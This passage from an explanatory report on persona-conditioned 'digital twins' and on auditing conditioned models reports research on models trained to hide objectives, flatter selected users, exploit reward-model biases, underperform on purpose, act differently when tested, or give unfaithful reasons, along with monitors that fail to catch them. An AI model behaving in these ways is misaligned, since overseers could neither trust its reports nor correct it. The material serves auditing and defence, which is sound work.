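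The researchers then found several faults in their set-up, corrected what they could and generated all 5,680 conversations again. They retrained the vectors, let the conversations run longer and had the unmodified model give every rating. This second round is exploratory, because they had already seen the real ratings. They also made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation, round 1 | Correlation, round 2 | Round 2 calls with a repeated sentence (%) |
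|---|---|---|---|
| Twin with persona card | 0.231 | 0.277 | 6 |
| Card and adapter | 0.206 | 0.129 | 74 |
| Card and steering | 0.133 | 0.004 | 38 |
| Card, adapter and steering | 0.154 | 0.094 | 69 |
| Regression on questionnaires | 0.242 | 0.242 | – |
| Regression on questionnaires and rating history | 0.330 | 0.330 | – |
| Real call, read by the same model | – | 0.321 | 0 |

In the second round, all three additions did significantly worse than the card alone. Repetition may be part of the reason. The last column counts calls in which a speaker repeated a whole sentence of at least four words, which never happened in the real conversations. Steered twins also took longer turns, with a median of 18 words compared with 4 in real calls. A repetitive conversation contains little evidence of how two people would get on. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because steering alone caused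 less of it than the adapter and still gave the worst predictions.

Steering has damaged dialogue in other tests too. *FATE-5* (2026) compares ways of giving a model a set of Big Five traits. Steered models expressed the right traits but scored only 2.6, 7.9 and 21.6 for naturalness on three base models. The paper's own trained method scored between 39.1 and 45.4 and also expressed the traits accurately.

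### What the simulated conversation added

The basic twins did nearly as well as the same model reading the real call (a correlation of 0.277 against 0.321), even though the twins' conversation was simulated. The difference could be due to chance. In a swap control, the researchers gave the model another pair's simulated conversation to rate, and the correlation fell to −0.038. Removing the persona card at the rating stage left most of the correlation intact. The useful information was therefore in the conversation, although it must have come from the two cards originally. A model that read both cards and predicted the liking directly reached only 0.181, so letting the twins talk seems to have brought out something about how the two people would get on.

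Some of this information was new. When the researchers removed everything that the regression with rating histories could predict, the twins' ratings still correlated with the real ones at 0.156 (interval 0.047 to 0.262). But adding the simulated conversation to that regression raised its correlation by only 0.026, which could easily be chance. A matching service that already has its users' ratings would therefore gain almost nothing from the basic twins. The gain for new users was larger (0.062) but also uncertain.

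The score of 0.321 on real calls is itself low, and other models do no better on this material. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) had four models rate how successful conversations from the same corpus were. The best correlation with participants' own reports was 0.28 from transcripts and 0.32 from audio. The best models could tell the most successful conversations from the least successful more than 90% of the time. On more ordinary pairs they were right less than 70% of the time, while always choosing the longer transcript was right 61% of the time. A better judge might score much higher on the real calls, and the twins' 0.277 would then look further from the limit.

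### Who liked whom more

An average for the pair is useful to a matchmaker, but a twin that acts for one person should give that person's rating. The basic twins did this poorly, and their ratings correlated with their owners' at only 0.23 to 0.24. That correlation was 0.08 higher than the one with the partner's rating, so the twins had captured something specific to their owners. In 223 of the pairs, one person liked the other more than they were liked in return. The twins identified that person only 53% to 54% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Comparing the two people's average past ratings identified them 56% of the time.

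The twins' ratings also averaged 4.3 to 4.5, while people's averaged 6.0. To correct this, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt giving the owner's average past rating, and had the twin read the real call. The twin's average rating rose to 5.71, and its typical error fell by nearly half. Its correlation with the owner's ratings rose only to 0.284, and that increase could be due to chance.

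The researchers conclude that the twin anchored on the stated rating, meaning it stayed close to that number and gave the conversation too little weight. Suppose a woman has given her past partners an average of 6. Without this information, her twin might rate a dull partner 3 and a delightful one 5. An anchored twin might rate them 5.8 and 6.1. Both ratings are now close to her average, but the gap between the partners has shrunk from 2 points to 0.3.

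When twins received someone else's rating history, the correlation fell to 0.005. They relied heavily on the number, but false information would mislead any method that uses a person's history. Better evidence of anchoring comes from a simple statistical formula that combined the twin's original rating with the owner's history. Its correlation was 0.301, at least as high as that of the twin with the history in its prompt. Few-shot examples had likewise given simulated evaluators little advantage over guessing each person's most frequent label.

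The history did help twins identify who had liked whom more after a simulated conversation. They were right 57.8% of the time, better than chance but about the same as using the history alone. Telling a twin how past partners had rated its owner did not help.

### Learning to combine the answers

The formula's success suggests leaving the final judgment to a separate small model. The researchers asked each twin seven questions after a call, such as whether it had felt liked, had enjoyed the call or would talk again. They then fitted a regression,

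predicted rating = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …,

where the x values are the twin's seven answers, the owner's questionnaire scores and the owner's rating history. They used ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ(real rating − predicted rating)² + λΣw².

The second term penalises large weights. Without it, the regression could give extreme weights to answers that largely duplicate one another, such as whether someone enjoyed the call and whether they would want another. The researchers fitted the weights on 1,148 ratings from 574 real calls outside the test set. Everyone shares the same weights, so the model learns how people in general turn impressions into a rating. Information about the individual comes from the inputs.

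The researchers had planned one comparison in advance, between this regression and the same regression without the twin's answers. They tested both on the 574 calls, predicting only ratings left out of the fit. The twin's answers raised the correlation with individuals' ratings from 0.204 to 0.260. The confidence interval for this gain of 0.056 just includes zero (−0.001 to 0.111). None of 200 random shuffles of the data produced a gain as large. Answers the model gave from the persona card alone, without a call, didn't help.

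On the test pairs, the full regression reached a correlation of 0.378 with the pair's real liking after simulated conversations, an improvement of 0.059 (interval 0.001 to 0.115) over the baseline with questionnaires and rating history. Not all of that gain came from the twin's answers. Without them, the new regression already improved on the baseline by 0.022, apparently because it weighed the rating history better. For individuals' ratings on the test pairs, the answers added 0.033, with an interval that includes zero (−0.004 to 0.072).

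The answers also made no difference to predictions of who had liked whom more, which were right about 61% of the time either way. The twin seems to help predict whether a conversation will go well, but the evidence of how one person's judgment differs from another's still comes from that person's past ratings.

As with DARPA's triage scores, an auditor can recalculate any prediction by hand, but would have to check the language model's seven answers separately.

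### Six faults that routine checks missed

The researchers list six problems that did not show up in the training loss or in ordinary checks of the output. Three concerned the steering vectors. In the first round, the person-specific part of each vector accounted for only 0.4% of its squared length. The vectors therefore pushed all the twins in almost the same direction, and 79% of the steered calls got stuck in loops. Retraining made the vectors more personal.

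It did not fix the other two problems with them. Steering a twin towards a Big Five trait slightly lowered its score for that trait on a questionnaire. And a person's own vector predicted their unseen speech no better than no vector. Someone else's vector did slightly worse than the person's own, so a builder who ran only a swap control could easily conclude that the person's own vector had captured something useful about them, when the wrong vector had simply made the predictions worse.

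The adapter made ratings unstable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, separate simulations of the same pair scored 0.09 to 0.11 with the adapter and 0.51 without it. The adapter was also still switched on when the twin answered the rating question, so low accuracy could mean either that the conversation had got worse or that the adapter had distorted the rating. Having the unmodified model reread the conversations and give the ratings distinguished between these explanations. It also made the ratings more stable, though less so than the basic twin's.

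The last fault was a limit of 40 turns per conversation. People's turns in these calls were very short, so 40 turns covered only the opening of a 25-minute call. In the second round, the researchers limited each conversation to 1,300 words instead, because reading more of a real call than that hardly improved predictions.

Fan (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, shows that a change of procedure can be mistaken for an effect of steering. In the original experiment, digital twins wrote about a time when they had felt grateful or had lacked control, then answered questions about their feelings. Fan replaced the writing with a steering vector in 100 twins. One strength increased reported gratitude as much as writing did, but higher strengths overshot, and at the highest, 28% of the twins gave unusable answers. For lack of control,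 even the weakest setting was too strong. Twins given the same shortened prompt but no vector reported as much fatigue as those that had written about lacking control. Leaving out the writing had therefore changed the answers by itself, which Fan could detect only because the experiment included these unsteered twins.

### What a report on twins should include

The twin researchers propose that anyone who uses twins to predict social outcomes should report six things:

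- a baseline that uses the same information about the people, including their past ratings;
- the score that the same model achieves on the real interaction;
- swap controls for both the persona and the conversation;
- accuracy for each individual, including who liked whom more, as well as for pair averages;
- a comparison of each person's adapter, vector or other personal component with someone else's;
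- how often twins repeat themselves, compared with real speakers.

The fifth item should also include a test with no personal component, because that comparison exposed the useless vectors. The second shows a builder which part to improve. In a pilot study of 1,030 pairs who had negotiated, the model predicted how much they liked each other afterwards with a correlation of 0.523 from the real negotiations, but only 0.159 from negotiations between their twins. A simple regression reached 0.227. Twins that negotiate therefore need a better simulation first. In the first conversations, by contrast, the simulation lost little and the judgment was the weaker step.

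### Training on speech instead of decisions

The study doesn't fairly test whether fine-tuning or steering can reproduce a person's judgment, because the adapter and the vectors were built from what people said in conversation but tested on whom they liked. In earlier work, personal adapters trained on annotators' own judgments did better than prompts. That approach was hardly possible here, because each person had only one to three past ratings. Those may be enough to show that someone rates generously, but not what kind of person they like.

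Other limits apply to all the twins. The researchers used one model and one question, and the average answer of 6 out of 7 left little room for differences. The model read only text, so it missed tone of voice and facial expressions. Each person appeared in only one test call, so the study can't show whether a twin and its owner would prefer the same stranger if they met two.

Training on speech is more useful when the aim is to sound like someone. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the experiment on style and opinions that Wellyanto and colleagues cite, used ten years of one volunteer's messages. Seven of the volunteer's friends ranked the real reply among replies from five systems. They preferred the adapter in 61% of comparisons with a system that only looked up old messages, and preferred a combination of the two in 61% of comparisons with the adapter alone. They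 still put the volunteer's real reply first more often than any system's. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, ranked one system's replies above the real ones, so convincing a stranger is little evidence that a twin resembles its owner.

Training on other people's writing may not even produce the intended personality. Krabbe and Shi (2026) tested this in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* using the Myers-Briggs types, a popular but much criticised scheme that sorts people into one of two categories on each of four dimensions. They fine-tuned two small models on forum posts labelled with the writer's type and on everyday dialogues labelled by a classifier. The models then played pairs of characters in three situations, such as neighbours arguing about masks in a supermarket. Three other language models predicted each character's type from the dialogue.

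The table shows what percentage of their combined verdicts were correct. Random guessing would get 50%. Krabbe and Shi trained a smaller and a larger adapter for each model, so the fine-tuned columns give two figures.

| Dimension | Ministral 8B, prompt only | Ministral 8B, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5 7B, prompt only | Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion or introversion | 59.6 | 46.2, 44.9 | 53.3 | 45.8, 42.9 |
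| Sensing or intuition | 62.0 | 50.0, 52.4 | 60.4 | 52.9, 54.9 |
| Thinking or feeling | 82.0 | 73.8, 72.9 | 79.1 | 77.8, 75.8 |
| Judging or perceiving | 76.0 | 63.3, 68.7 | 72.9 | 67.3, 66.9 |

The prompted models did better in every comparison, and all but one of the differences were statistically significant. One likely reason is that the fine-tuned models also learned the style of forum posts. One character criticised another harshly and then signed off with "Love you lots!", which would be odd in most of the situations tested. Such leakage from the training data can hide the trait that the builder wanted.

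The evidence against fine-tuning is weaker than the table suggests, because the three judging models often disagreed. On sensing and intuition, their agreement was close to chance for most versions, so those scores may reflect the judges more than the characters. Krabbe and Shi recommend that human experts check some of the verdicts. They also varied only the size of the adapter, so better-matched training data or a different training set-up might still have helped.

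## Finding out what a conditioned model has absorbed

Suppose a hospital is about to buy a triage model that the seller says decides as the hospital's chief medic would. An auditor has to check this claim before anyone relies on the model. If the seller cooperates, the auditor can read whatever went into the model, but that won't fully settle the question, whichever conditioning method the seller used.

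| Method | What the auditor can inspect | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Description in the prompt | Every word of it | Which parts affect decisions, and where the model falls back on its own defaults |
| Few-shot examples | The cases and the medic's answers | Which of the many rules that fit them the model follows |
| Fine-tuning | The training data, if the seller supplies it, and the change in the weights | What else the model learned from the data, and how far it spreads |
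| Activation steering | The vector, the layer and the strength | Whether the vector's label matches its effect on decisions |

Attribute scores like those in DARPA's programme leave an auditor less to find out, because the auditor can recalculate each choice from them. The hardest models to audit are fine-tuned ones supplied without their training data, and much of the research on auditing is about these models.

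### Searching for a hidden aim

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested whether people could find an aim that training had put into a model. The model had learned to exploit biases in a reward model, an automatic grader that scores answers during training, and to hide this. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) reports that there were 52 biases to uncover and that not every team succeeded, even with tens of hours of work. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden aim.

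Once people know the answer, they can't repeat such a search, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models for an AI agent to audit. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to admit it. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It questioned each model and made ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right.

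With ordinary chat, 35.5% of audits succeeded. The most useful tools had another model write many varied prompts. In one, the audited model continued plain text outside the chat format, which raised success to 58.0%. In another, the audited model wrote the user's next message instead of its own, and success rose to 53.2%. Most tools that read or changed activations helped much less. Steering the models towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have.

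Some behaviours depended on who was asking. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary questioning rarely revealed this. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits in the versions with weaker concealment training. A personal model could have a similar quirk. One trained on a junior doctor's decisions, for example, might defer to anyone who signs as a consultant.

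Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate across all the tools ranged from 51.3% for models trained on documents with weaker concealment training to 22.2% for models trained on conversations with stronger concealment training. A model trained on a medic's decisions also learns from examples, so it may be closer to the harder group. But its builder normally has no reason to train it to hide anything, and many of the 56 models readily described their behaviour before the concealment training. An auditor can therefore reasonably start by asking the model directly.

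### Comparing the model before and after training

An auditor who has both the original model and the fine-tuned one can look for differences between them. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran both versions on 10,000 random web texts that had nothing to do with the training. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the change in the activations at the middle layer:

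δ = mean(h after training − h before training).

To interpret this difference, they first inserted it into a simple prompt and recorded which words the model then predicted as likely. They also used it as a steering vector, so that the fine-tuned model exaggerated whatever training had added. When steered this way, one model that had learned false facts about baking answered unrelated requests with cake recipes.

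The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and had it work out what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. With five questions to each pair of models, the agent identified at least the broad topic or aim for 91% of them. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the results got most of the finer details for only 30% of the models.

The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its error by leaning towards baking even when the input is about something else. Mixing in a tenth as much unrelated text weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the agents' average grade never rose above the grade for naming only the topic. A builder may mix in ordinary text for a good reason, such as preserving the model's general abilities, so weak traces are not evidence of concealment.

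Diff Mining, the newer method from Kocher and colleagues, copes better with mixed data. It needs only the scores that each version gives to every possible next token, which a seller could provide without handing over the weights. For each token v, it calculates

Δ(v) = score after training − score before training,

and counts how often v is among the tokens with the largest increases. The method found more relevant words than activation differences did at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much unrelated text as training data. In models with many implanted biases, a single pass found words related to more than a third of them. It also picked up habits that nobody had intended to teach. One model had learned to favour fragments of words in capitals, apparently from the headings of its training documents.

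Auditors can also analyse the changed weights. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a method that finds the main directions in which training changed each layer, then flags inputs that strongly activate them. Researchers have tested this method on single inputs with hidden triggers and the activation methods on whole models, so their accuracy can't be compared.

Some of the change that training makes in a model has nothing to do with the person. When Hunter and colleagues trained models on 24 different traits, about half the length of each shift in activations was common to all the traits. Training on opposite traits did not produce opposite shifts. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's tendency to name particular animals changed even when the training data contained no intended preference. The auditor therefore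 also needs a copy trained on neutral examples for comparison, which usually only the builder can provide.

These methods would probably reveal that the medic's model was trained on accidents, but it is less clear that they would reveal how she weighs severity against age. They can sometimes detect a preference. One of the 33 models had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and cats appeared throughout its traces. The medic's priorities may be harder to detect because they connect the facts of a case to a decision, rather than forming a single theme like cats.

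Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that such connections are hard to read from activations. They tested three tools that had helped auditors find implanted behaviours. An AI agent used the tools to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a behaviour that the model had not been specially trained to show. None of the tools made the predictions more accurate. Their output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other.

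### Trait vectors as an alarm

If the auditor already suspects a particular trait, a steering vector for that trait can serve as a measuring instrument. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, developed this use. As Lambert describes it, a language model writes the contrasting prompts from a short description of the trait, and the builder then computes the vector v in the usual way. The position of any activation h along the trait is

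h · v / |v|,

the length of h in the direction of v. Measured at the last token of a prompt, this number predicts how strongly the coming answer will show the trait, before the model has written a word.

The builder can use the same calculation to screen training data, by measuring how far each example's activations differ from the original model's along v. Examples with a large difference are likely to shift the model's character. According to Lambert, this catches examples that ordinary content filters miss. For the manager who rates agreeable answers highly, the builder could find and remove the ratings that would teach the most flattery. Alternatively, the builder could add v during training, so that training has to change the weights less in that direction.

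In three large collections of human preferences, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that people preferred validating answers only slightly on average, and that this preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. A person's ratings therefore don't necessarily teach flattery, and the manager's own ratings need checking. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) presents a way to do this before training, by identifying the concepts that separate preferred answers from rejected ones and having people decide which of them the model should learn.

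Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to tracking a model during training. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, they used seven trait vectors, including those for honesty, harmlessness and sycophancy. Every ten training steps, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activation had moved along each vector. They then used a statistical model to predict from these seven measurements how often the language model would give misaligned answers. They counted a saved version as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

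On data sets not used for calibration, this alarm missed 4 of 217 dangerous versions and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. A single vector for "evil" missed 8 and wrongly flagged 64. The choice of traits mattered, because seven vectors for unrelated qualities such as humour and formality missed 37% of the dangerous versions. The size of the shift was a poor guide by itself. Training a Llama model on safe advice about extreme sports moved it 72% as far as training it on dangerous advice, yet it gave almost no misaligned answers.

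The alarm rarely gave advance warning. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, it went off at the same checkpoint where misaligned answers became common. It also needed calibration for each kind of model. When the researchers applied it to a larger Qwen model without recalibrating, it missed every dangerous version, and after recalibration it still missed 16%. It failed, too, on models that were misaligned before training began, so an auditor who receives only a finished model can't rely on the alarm. And none of the seven vectors would show that a medic's model puts too much weight on age.

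### Whether the written reason is the real one

Many models can write a reason for each decision, but that reason may leave out what influenced the decision. A common test plants a hint in a question, such as an answer that a professor supposedly favours. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which reasoning models' explanations mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. They may still be more faithful than explanations from models that don't reason first. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models did much better, although it used only one type of hint.

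Whether a model's written reasoning is faithful may also depend on how difficult the decision is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research finding that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, but that a model can also keep writing long after it has settled on one. Choosing between two casualties may need little written reasoning, so the auditor should be especially careful with the reasons a model gives for quick choices.

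Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations in a more practical way. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted what it would say about a similar patient, with and without seeing the explanation. The researchers measured the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

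gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. Gains ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models, so the explanations contained useful information about how the models decided. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

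One of the misleading explanations came from GPT-5.2. In the scenario, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. The model chose to stay on course and explained that it should not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. The two decisions together suggest a preference for saving women, but an auditor who had read only the first answer would have recorded a rule against intervening.

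A model can also describe its priorities in numbers. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on the choices of 100 invented decision-makers, each with random weights for the features of the options. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats by features such as ceiling height and floor area. The training data included the choices but not the weights. The researchers used the model's new decisions to estimate the weights it had learned, then asked it in separate conversations how heavily it weighed each feature. Its answers correlated with the learned weights at 0.54, compared with 0.10 for the original model, so common sense can't explain the result.

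Training the model to report the correct weights for half of the decision-makers raised the correlation for the others to 0.74. For preferences that the researchers had not trained into the model, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71. This is promising for audits of personal models, but a correlation of 0.74 leaves almost half of the variation in the weights unexplained. An auditor who can submit enough cases can instead estimate the weights directly from the decisions.

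### A behavioural audit

An audit based on decisions works for every method, since the auditor only has to submit cases and read the answers. It should begin after the builder has stopped changing the model. The auditor writes perhaps 200 new accident cases, and the medic judges them without seeing the model's answers. Some weeks later she judges some of them again to measure her test-retest ceiling. An accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about six points either way with 200 cases, and about 13 with 50.

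Some of the cases should come in pairs that differ in one fact. Karvonen and colleagues used such edits to find the causes of odd behaviour. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers a piece of code could produce in 26 of its 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30. An auditor could likewise change a casualty's sex, age or job and run each version many times. The medic has to judge both versions too, because a change in the model's decision is a fault only if she would have decided differently from the model.

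The next set of cases should come from outside the original field. If the hospital may use the model for chemical leaks or staff rotas, the medic should judge some of those cases too, and the auditor should report the results for each field separately. Otherwise, a good average could hide a field where the model is no better than guessing.

To find out whether the model has learned how this medic judges or only how medics judge in general, the auditor should repeat the test with another medic's profile. The twin study showed that the test should also be run without a profile. If the model is fine-tuned, only its builder can switch it to another medic. An easier alternative is to have a second medic judge the same cases. If the model agrees with both medics equally often, it probably hasn't learned much that is specific to the first.

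In the last part, the auditor looks for traits that nobody asked for by asking the conditioned model and the original the same questions about flattery, harmful requests, patience and anything else that earlier experiments have found to shift. AuditBench's results suggest having another model write a wide variety of these prompts, as if from different kinds of user, with some formatted as accident reports.

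Even a thorough audit can miss rare behaviour. A trait that appears in 1% of answers has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 test questions, and a 5% chance of never appearing in 300. If the trait depends on a trigger that none of the questions contains, asking more questions without that trigger won't reveal it.

Deliberate deception is even harder to detect. Kocher and colleagues describe an exercise in which auditors had to decide which of five models were underperforming on purpose. The auditors classified only one model correctly. A model might also behave differently when it recognises a test, and there is usually no independent way to check whether this has happened.

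An audit also can't rule out that the model follows a different rule from the medic's that fits every test case. For example, if the worst injured casualty was always the youngest, the model could be judging by age. The results apply only to the version tested, so changing the base model, prompt or steering strength requires another audit.
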